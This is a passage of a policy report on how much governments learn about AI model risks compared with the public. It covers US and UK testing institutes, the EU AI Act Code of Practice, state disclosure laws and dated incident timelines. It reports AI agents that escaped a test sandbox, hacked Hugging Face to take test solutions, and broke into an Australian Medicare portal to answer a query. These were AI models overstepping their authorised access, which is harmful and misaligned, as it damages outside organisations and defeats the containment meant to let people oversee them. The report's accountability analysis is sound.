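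Leadership turnover could also explain the missing results, since a small center with no permanent leader might publish less without being told to. Khanna writes that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was forced out as head in April 2026 after four days, and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head.

The White House may also have gained more control over the center. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press (AP) that the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more money and influence. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

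The halt is therefore plausible but not confirmed. It probably affected public reporting on American models less than the headlines suggest, because CAISI had published no report devoted to an American model since December 2024, a year and a half before the Journal's article. A halt would matter more if it also kept CAISI's findings out of developers' cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers CAISI's tests and its later card for GPT-6 Astra does not, but two cards from one company are too few to establish that government policy caused the difference.

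### A framework for participants only

The executive order's 60-day deadline for the voluntary framework was 1 August 2026. Two days later the White House said that it had finished the framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

On 4 August, White House staff discussed the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House had no plan to release the framework and that only participating companies would get the details. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) points out that this left American allies, as well as researchers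 and other companies, guessing about its contents.

A detailed test result could show an attacker which model to use and for what. The framework's rules for submitting a model would usually reveal much less, and the White House had already discussed them with several companies. The government could probably publish the procedures, including how long it keeps a model and who receives the results, while withholding the threshold and the test questions. Publishing the threshold is harder to justify because a developer that knew it exactly could try to make a model score just below it.

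In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that has seen the rules can plan its release around the government's tests more easily than a small developer that has not.

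The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported that the government had no duty to release results or name the companies that had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra. This partly explains why Astra's system card contains no American government results. The government apparently had the chance to test the model, but neither the card nor Altman's statement shows what it found or whether CAISI was involved.

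### Who tests American models first

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them. A Reuters story carried by CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

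The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The American official gave two reasons: the companies were American, and the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official also said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model".

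The effect on UK AISI is less certain than the request itself. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, but it said this was because the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and it did not mention the White House. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. That is compatible with the American official's account if the US government reviewed Astra first.

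The White House appears to have dropped the request within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without objection from the administration. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays the report and describes the original request as covering all access before release. Politico described a narrower request that would have allowed the British tests once the Americans had finished. The evidence for the original request is stronger than the evidence for the reversal, which rests on the Telegraph's report.

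The episode matters to the public as well as to the British government, because UK AISI published most of the government test results on named American models in 2026. If Washington delays access to a model, the institute has less time to test it before release and will probably have less to publish. American officials can therefore affect what the public learns from British tests, even though they have no authority over the institute.

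### What the public can still learn

The public record of American government testing now consists mostly of signs that tests took place. The table gives examples from 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Evidence of government access or testing | Domain | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI's answers to a survey | Cyber and biology | No government report |
| ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI's account of its work with CAISI | Security of the product | An attack, described after OpenAI had fixed the flaws |
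| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's system card | Cyber and biology | OpenAI's sections on the tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | Altman's statement | Not given | None in the system card |
| Unreleased models tested by May 2026 | NIST's announcement | Not given | None |

OpenAI provided the information in four of the five cases. Readers depend on companies choosing to mention the government's work. Under new agreements, CAISI can test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the announcement gives no results for any of them.

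Partners outside the government can also publish work the center helped produce. Scale AI ran about 30 models on DualChem, the chemistry test it developed with CAISI, and announced the results itself. FedScoop reports that the models answered about half of the questions correctly on average. They also answered most questions they had identified as potentially dangerous, and were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

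Public evidence of this kind is hardest to obtain for a model's most dangerous abilities. Scale could test models it had access to, but an outside company usually cannot test an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, or use classified questions. When the government runs those tests, outsiders may learn that it had the model and sometimes which domain it examined, but rarely the result.

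## Laws that give regulators a fuller report than the public

UK AISI and CAISI see what developers agree to show them. The European Union and some American states specify by law what developers must report, so readers can compare what developers must tell regulators with what they must tell the public. The legal texts don't show whether regulators have received this information.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". These are roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could do harm on a large scale. Article 55 requires their developers to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act gives little guidance on what a full safety report should contain. That detail is in the Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers may sign to show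 that they comply with the Act.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The developer must also look for other systemic risks, and it reports on all these risks in the Model Report.

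### What a Model Report contains

| Part of the report | What the developer must give the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Model description | An outline of the architecture, training, abilities, uses and versions; the principles the model should follow; the topics it should refuse; the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything |
| Reasons for release | A detailed case that the risks are acceptable; the safety margins; the conditions under which the case would fail; how the company made its decision |
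| Risk analysis | How the company identified the risks; estimates of the probability and severity of harm; the risks with safeguards in place compared with those when testers draw out the model's full abilities |
| Test results | All results relevant to the risks; the tasks, methods and scoring; at least five random samples from each relevant test; the access and resources that testers had |
| Mitigations | All safety and security measures, with the limitations of the safety measures |
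| Outside reports | Available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers; reasons for the choice of evaluators, or for having none |
| Later changes | Plans for developing the model over the next six months; how future models may differ; developments that change the wider risk, such as reasoning that people find harder to read |

This list covers most of what developers could otherwise withhold from a government. The most striking item is the developer's reasons for releasing the model, because the joint US and UK reports of 2024 mention no such document from Anthropic or OpenAI. Under the Code, a developer that relies on its filters has to explain why they are good enough and what would prove that explanation wrong.

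The random samples let the AI Office check a developer's interpretation of its own tests, but five samples can easily miss rare behaviour. For example, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside projects in 12% of runs in one UK AISI test. Five random runs would have about a 47% chance (1 − 0.88⁵) of including at least one attack. For behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, the chance is about 5%.

The Code partly makes up for this. A developer must also include any record that "materially" informs the understanding of a risk, and must send a sufficiently large number of further random samples if the AI Office asks. With 300 samples, the chance of catching the behaviour that appears in 1% of them would rise to about 95%. But the AI Office would need a reason to ask, and the developer decides which records are important enough to include at first.

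### When the report arrives

A signatory must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it places the model on the EU market. The signatory can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for release and any changes in the wider risk, but it need not include the full test results. For a model released on Monday 1 June 2026, the full report could have arrived as late as 22 June.

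UK AISI and CAISI seek access to a model before release, but the AI Office may not receive a much fuller account of the risks until customers are already using the model.

The AI Office may learn that a powerful model is coming before the public does, though without yet having its test results. The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold for systemic risk. A signatory must also complete its Framework, the general policy by which it assesses and limits risks, at least two weeks before releasing the model, then show the office an unredacted copy within five business days.

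The developer must update the Model Report when a serious incident, near miss, new ability or other development materially weakens its case that the risks are acceptable. If the developer changes a model deliberately, it must finish the update before offering the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months. This six-month requirement does not apply if the model's abilities, tendencies and permitted actions have not changed, a better model is less than a month away, or the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

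OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public account of how it meets these duties, is slightly looser than the Code. OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether an update is necessary, and will not consider one necessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed, a word that the Code's exception for unchanged models does not contain.

### What the AI Office may not see

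Developers may redact the copy of the Model Report they send to the AI Office only where national security laws that apply to them require it. They cannot remove commercial secrets or details of safeguards from that copy.

The national security exception could still keep important material from the AI Office. If the US government shared a result from its classified tests with an American developer, US law might prevent the developer from passing it on. The office could then have the company's own test results but not the American government's.

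Samwald and colleagues require developers to include outside evaluators' reports in the Model Report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and let evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. A nondisclosure agreement between a developer and a tester could therefore keep some findings out of the Model Report. Smaller companies may also give less detail to reflect their size and capacity.

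Developers must report serious incidents separately. The first report is due within two days of learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A final report, including an analysis of the cause, is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The Code does not require developers to publish any of these reports.

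### The published summary

The public is entitled to much less. Signatories must publish a summary of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must describe, at a high level, the risk assessment results and the safety and security measures. Signatories may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would make those measures less effective.

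The condition does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the developer decides first. On a narrow reading, a developer could withhold the summary unless outsiders needed it to deal with a particular risk. A broader reading would require a published summary for nearly every leading model, because independent researchers can nearly always help assess the risks. The broader reading has some support in the Code's recitals, under which every measure should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

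Even on the broader reading, the summary can omit the reasons for release, the random samples, the outside evaluators' reports and the plans for future models. The Code also doesn't require developers to mark what they remove. METR could judge Anthropic's redactions because the company gave it both versions of its sabotage report. The AI Office can make the same comparison whenever a signatory publishes a summary, but the Code doesn't require it to tell readers whether the summary is fair.

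### The exemption for similarly safe models

Developers don't have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier "safe reference model". The reference model can be one released before the Code was published, or one that has completed the full risk assessment, was found to have acceptable risks, and has a Model Report that the AI Office has received. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

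The new model then has to pass three tests:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, allowing for a negligible margin of error.
3. The developer knows of no difference, for example in architecture or safeguards, that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially.

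Suppose a reference model scored 62% and 48% on two benchmarks of hacking ability. A smaller new model that scores 60% and 48% passes the second test. If it scored 75% on the first benchmark, it would normally fail the test, although the Code lets developers disregard a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk.

The exemption will mostly help developers of smaller or cheaper versions, because a new flagship model usually scores higher than its predecessors. The public can still lose information, because a model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference without ever having had a Model Report, and the developer does not have to publish its comparison. The developer must still submit a Model Report for a similarly safe model to the AI Office and justify the comparison in it.

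The wording also leaves a gap for models that are similarly safe on one risk, such as cyberattacks, but more dangerous on another. For the six-monthly updates, Samwald and colleagues specify that a model must qualify on each risk the developer has identified, but they do not repeat this condition for the published summary.

### A published framework compared with the Code

The Code provides for a public summary of the Framework on similar terms. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the "publicly available summary" of the Framework it prepared under the Code, so readers can compare that summary with the Code's list of required contents.

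| Required in the Framework | In OpenAI's public summary |
|---|---|
| Risk tiers and how they determine whether a risk is acceptable | Three tiers each for cyber, CBRN and loss of control; none for manipulation |
| Safeguards needed at each tier | A general description, not divided by tier |
| Estimates of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | None |
| When the company will run extra tests, and why | Two examples of possible triggers |
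| How input from outsiders, including governments, affects decisions to proceed | Experts may advise on a release; no procedure for governments |
| Who is responsible for managing the risks | Included |
| How the company updates the Framework | Included |

The most informative difference is that the public document omits the forecasts and the assumptions behind them. For each risk with tiers, a signatory has to estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. If OpenAI followed the Code, the AI Office has the company's forecasts and assumptions. Such a forecast could change someone's view of how soon stronger protections will be necessary.

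The gap on manipulation probably has another cause. The Code requires tiers for all four of its named risks, but OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says the approach is still in early development. The company may have sent the AI Office a fuller analysis, but more likely it does not have one yet.

### A system card compared with the Code

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra allows a similar comparison for a single model. OpenAI signed the Code, so it owes the AI Office a Model Report on Astra if it has placed the model on the EU market. The company records its risk assessment in a Model Report and publishes "details" of the assessment separately, in system cards or elsewhere.

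| Required in a Model Report | In the Astra card? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Yes | The card has results on hacking, biology, alignment and monitoring |
| All relevant test results | Can't be judged | Readers do not know what other tests OpenAI ran |
| Outside reports | Partly | The card covers findings by UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, but OpenAI has the final say over its cards |
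| Access and resources of outside testers | Partly | The card gives the length of access for Apollo Research but not for SecureBio or Irregular |
| Results of risk modelling | Partly | OpenAI withheld details of its scenarios for biological attacks |
| All safety measures | Partly | The card summarises an internal Safeguards Report |
| Detailed reasons for release | Partly | The internal Safeguards Report, which informed the decision, contains further details |
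| Random samples from the tests | Can't be judged | Readers cannot check how a company selected any examples it prints |

The known omissions are mostly details of safeguards and attack scenarios. The Code lets developers remove material from the public summary to keep safeguards effective, so these omissions are compatible with it as long as the AI Office received the full material.

That material could be important. Astra has a Critical cyber rating, so whether it is safe to sell depends heavily on its protections. The AI Office should have a description of every protection, its limitations and the conditions under which OpenAI's case for release would fail, while the public has OpenAI's summary.

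The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for evaluating most risks, including time to prepare the tests and analyse the results. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had access to Astra for three days. This isn't necessarily a breach, because the 20 days are an example rather than a fixed rule, and OpenAI may have relied on other evaluators to meet the requirement. The AI Office should be able to tell whether OpenAI met it from the Model Report, because the Code requires the report to describe each evaluator's access and resources.

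Other cards cover different items. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Anthropic with reporting how it varied the computing effort in cyber and CBRN tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Signatories must describe such choices in the Model Report, because a model given too little time or too few attempts may look safer than it is. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes a much larger comparison, matching passages from companies' public documents to the safety measures in the Code's third draft.

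### Independent researchers as a third audience

The Code also gives some outside researchers access that the public does not have. After releasing a model, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory must publish its criteria for choosing these evaluators. Similarly safe models are exempt from these requirements too.

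Researchers can publish what they find. A developer may not retaliate against them if they follow certain rules, such as not endangering public safety. It normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, but it can in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

If signatories carry this out fully, the public could learn things about a released model that are in neither the system card nor the published summary. But the Code, like OpenAI's terms in 2025, protects the freedom to publish results only when the testing takes place after release, so it does little for readers who want to know what evaluators found before release.

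### Who signed the Code

The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American signatories, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha among the European ones. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it owes a Model Report on the same terms as OpenAI but has not accepted the Code's measures on general documentation and copyright.

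Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, according to *AI Act*, a guide to the Code by the law firm UGGC Avocats, and was still the most prominent company outside it in January 2026. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it can show this by other means and has not promised the AI Office a Model Report. The law firm adds that the Commission has announced stricter checks for companies that do not sign.

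Signing the Code does not prove that a developer complies with the Act. The Code states that even following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It protects business secrets and intellectual property in particular, along with investigations and public and national security. Officials must request only the data they strictly need and protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures. Samwald and colleagues confirm that the rule covers everything signatories send the AI Office under the safety chapter.

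The same rule covers a second set of documents, which developers must keep but send only on request. These describe each model's technical features, data and use of energy and computing power in more detail. The AI Office must state a legal basis and purpose when it asks for them, according to the Code's transparency chapter, reproduced on an unofficial website by Zacherl (2025) in *Code of Practice*. Companies that build products on a model can also get part of this documentation. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* is an online form for such requests. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing the documents.

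Article 78 would probably still let the AI Office publish some of what it knows. The office could disclose how many Model Reports it holds, or which companies have sent them late, without revealing a business secret. It could also publish general conclusions, as long as readers could not work out protected details from them.

EU citizens and residents can ask the Commission for documents under a separate law on public access, Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A request for a recent Model Report would therefore face much the same obstacles as a British request for documents that a developer gave UK AISI.

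The Act also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it adequately. UK AISI might not qualify, because it does not consider itself a regulator. The government testers with the most experience may therefore be unable to read the Commission's account of a model's risks, even if it is the fullest written account.

### Powers to demand documents and test models

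The AI Office can obtain information that developers do not volunteer. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents and other information that it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access to the model through the developer's software interface or by other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a risk, and if necessary to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

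Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include refusing to give access to a model and answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The AI Office has powers that UK AISI and CAISI lack, but it needs staff who can use them. Its resources include a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, describes the office's approach before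 August as very cooperative.

Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. GPT-5 was released five days after the cut-off, so it does not get the extra time.

### What the AI Office has actually received

There is little public evidence that developers have delivered their Model Reports. OpenAI describes preparing them, but does not list them or say whether the public can read them. It is unclear how many Model Reports the AI Office holds, or whether any developer has published a full report or a document labelled as a summary of one. A system card might serve as the published summary, since the Code does not prescribe a title or format.

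There is better evidence that the office and the companies are in contact. Signatories and the AI Office discussed how to carry out parts of the safety chapter on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, report that OpenAI told the office about its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. The office's first formal requests for information, in August, included extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. The office may have asked these questions because Model Reports were missing or inadequate, but it could also have wanted answers from non-signatories, or formal answers so that it could punish developers for false ones.

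### California, New York and Illinois

By contrast, the main safety report under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is public. A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the involvement of outside evaluators. It can put this information in a system card. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

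| | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Public report on a new model | Summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate risks | Transparency report |
| Fuller version for the regulator | Yes, by release or up to 15 business days later | No automatic right to one |
| Permitted removals from the public version | Details that would weaken safeguards or security; sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets; details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything the law requires |
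| Explanation of removals | Not required | Required as far as the reasons for secrecy allow |

OpenAI treats its Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document under two names. California requires the transparency report to be public, but the public version may not be the full Model Report. OpenAI could meet California's requirement with its system card and send the AI Office a longer text.

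SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The EU's Model Report is due only when a developer puts a model on the market, although it must include an outline of future models. California could therefore learn about risks from a model that the public has never heard of and that does not yet have a Model Report, but only through the developer's own summary.

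The act exempts these summaries and developers' reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents each year, which may show how many there were but not which companies were responsible.

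New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it follows much of California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits. An auditor with access to the company's files could check a summary against the full assessment, which regulators cannot do under the other state laws when they receive only the summary.

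## Cases that show when governments knew more than the public

Dated records from several incidents since 2025 show when a developer, a government and the public each learned of the same event. Disclosure laws set deadlines, but they don't show when anyone received a warning.

These cases can show that a confidential channel worked or failed once, but they are poor evidence of how often it does either. A parliament may hear about a late warning, while a flaw that a government reports privately and a company fixes may never become public. The known cases also leave out incidents that a developer told nobody about.

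| What there was to know | Developer knew | A government knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent had two security flaws | When CAISI reported them, in 2025 | Before OpenAI did | 12 September 2025, after the fix |
| OpenAI's test agents could reach the open internet | By about 26 May 2026 | Unknown | 26 August 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | 18 or 19 July 2026 | Soon afterwards, according to an anonymous source | 21 July 2026 |
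| An OpenAI agent had breached Australia's Medicare portal | 11 or 12 August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 24 September 2026 |

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran without the usual filters, in an isolated environment where they could install software packages but were not supposed to reach the wider internet. According to OpenAI (2026), they found a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied the packages and used it to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took test solutions from its database.

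OpenAI had seen early signs of trouble weeks before. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that models under test had reached the web by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. OpenAI later conceded that it could have responded sooner to some of these signals. The public learned of them from the company's technical report of 26 August, three months after the models reached the web. Nothing published shows that any government heard of them earlier.

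The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI staff didn't find traces of the escape in their logs until the weekend of 18–19 July, and the two companies first spoke about it on or around 20 July. These dates come from Satter, Seetharaman and Cai's *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which relied partly on anonymous sources. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify any. OpenAI publicly named its models as the attackers on 21 July.

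American law enforcement therefore learned of the attack from the victim before OpenAI knew that its own models had carried it out. If the reported dates are right, the government can't have known who was responsible more than about three days before the public did.

It is unclear whether CAISI or UK AISI had even that much warning. OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach, according to an anonymous source in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. A company spokesperson confirmed contact with law enforcement and "other government authorities" but did not name them. OpenAI's notice of 21 July cites UK AISI's published tests of GPT-5.6 Sol as evidence of what such models can do, but does not mention any warning to the institute. OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the attack, but may not have done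 so before telling the public.

Parts of the US government still lacked information weeks later. House members asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August but received only some of them, on 31 August, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). When Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 9 September, he based much of his letter on a public assessment by METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Three researchers from the two organisations had spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour.

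The researchers had seen records that Congress had not, but their access was limited too. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, Hawley complained that the researchers could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. The researchers' assessment mainly covered 7 to 13 July and did not establish when OpenAI first knew of the agents' unauthorised behaviour. The next day, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models' risks, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). His request suggests he did not think the agencies already had it.

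The internal model also shows a gap in pre-deployment testing. OpenAI describes it as a research prototype that it never intended to release. A government that receives models when they are about to be released might never see one like it, even if the company keeps to its agreement.

US law does little to fill this gap. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien point out in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that no federal rule requires developers to report on internal models or incidents. They think the attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, New York and Illinois, and that even a report under those states' laws would be little more than a summary. They suggest extending the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 to models that a company has begun to use internally. The government would then see those models earlier, if the company took part.

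Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had caused breaches during tests. As in OpenAI's case, it is unclear whether American or British government testers heard about the breaches before the public did.

### The Medicare portal breach

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for other organisations its models had affected. It found that in June an experimental model had broken into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site publishes statistics and doesn't hold individual medical records.

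OpenAI had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it found a way to run commands on the agency's server and searched internal files for the answer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

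The timing is unusually well documented because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November, at a senator's request. The table follows the chronology in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and takes later dates from press reports.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaches the portal |
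| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for reports of security flaws |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, informs the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline |
| 17 September | Advisers to the responsible minister receive a briefing |
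| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises and describes activity at three other agencies |

OpenAI knew about the breach for about a month before it told anyone in the Australian government. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Albanese criticised the delay and the use of a public mailbox. The government had not discovered the breach itself in the 84 days between the break-in and the email, so it relied entirely on OpenAI to learn of it.

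The government then knew about the incident for two weeks before the public did. For the first week, the information stayed within Services Australia, which rated the incident's impact as "low", and the Australian Signals Directorate, which heard on 15 September. The AI Safety Institute heard only five days before the public, and not directly from OpenAI. A representative of the minister suggested informing the institute because "we will get asked when they were advised".

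The lead still gave Services Australia time to confirm the flaw, take the portal offline and start repairing the code before potential attackers heard about it. Security was only one reason for the secrecy. Staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, and the agency's head of information security planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without mutual consent.

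On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare incident. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* explains that cases affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track", under which OpenAI intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. For eight days, therefore, the Australian government knew of a serious incident that was missing from OpenAI's public reports.

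The government got its information before the public did, but that information was no more accurate. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. A briefing document for the minister repeated this on 18 September. But in its public apology, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

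This difference could change how someone judges the risk, because an intruder with working credentials may be able to return after the original flaw is fixed. OpenAI may have discovered the mistake between the two statements and corrected it privately before doing so publicly. But the documents show that the company's later public account contradicted a reassurance the minister had received.

The apology also made public what had happened at the other three agencies. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the model had obtained system logs and settings through a public mapping tool. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to bypass access controls had failed. OpenAI had identified all this activity in mid-August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason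 Kwon, was due before a parliamentary committee on 6 October, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

### Access that came late or not at all

Governments lose the chance to learn about a model before the public does when the developer gives them access late. In April 2024, Politico reported that several leading developers had not given UK AISI access to new models before release, although the main companies had backed such testing at Bletchley Park five months earlier. These early failures show that a company could support testing in principle and still release a model without it. They don't represent the whole arrangement, though, since the institute had begun pre-deployment tests by February 2024 and later that year tested both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release.

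In August 2025, a group of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its safety commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had released that March. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through safety checks by UK AISI among others. This reply does not settle the dispute, which concerned timing. A test after release can still find faults, but it gives the government no earlier warning than the public.

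When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations in 2026, those organisations could learn things by using it that the British government's testers could not.

The European Commission made its first binding requests for information in late August 2026. The requests are weak evidence that it knew less than the Code of Practice entitles it to know. Complete and current Model Reports would already have answered many questions about developers' duties under Article 55, but the Commission may have had other reasons to ask, such as wanting an update on security after the Hugging Face attack.

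### When the government found the problem first

Governments have most clearly known more than the public when their own staff found the problem. In 2025, CAISI found a danger to users of ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI or the public knew of it. Its report led OpenAI to remove the danger before the public heard about it, which is how supporters of the confidential channel intend it to work.

UK AISI also knew before the public when agents in one of its own tests acted against outsiders in July 2026. It knew a week earlier, half the lead the Australian government had in the Medicare case, and it had the full logs from the start instead of a company's description.

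In both cases, the government could learn of a problem without waiting for a developer to notice it, investigate it and decide whom to tell. That advantage applies only to the models and situations that the testers examine. CAISI's work on a finished product could not have revealed what an unreleased OpenAI model was doing on an Australian server.

The ChatGPT Agent case is public only because OpenAI described it when it wanted to show that working with governments had made its products safer. Most of the weaknesses that UK AISI reported to the company that year have no public date of discovery or repair. Some may have given the British government a longer or more important lead over the public than any of the cases above.

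## Arguments for and against confidentiality, and ways between

CAISI and OpenAI kept the flaws in ChatGPT Agent secret until OpenAI had fixed them, which is easy to defend. Other cases are harder because some material never becomes safe to publish, and sometimes the company that asks for secrecy also profits from it.

### The case for confidentiality

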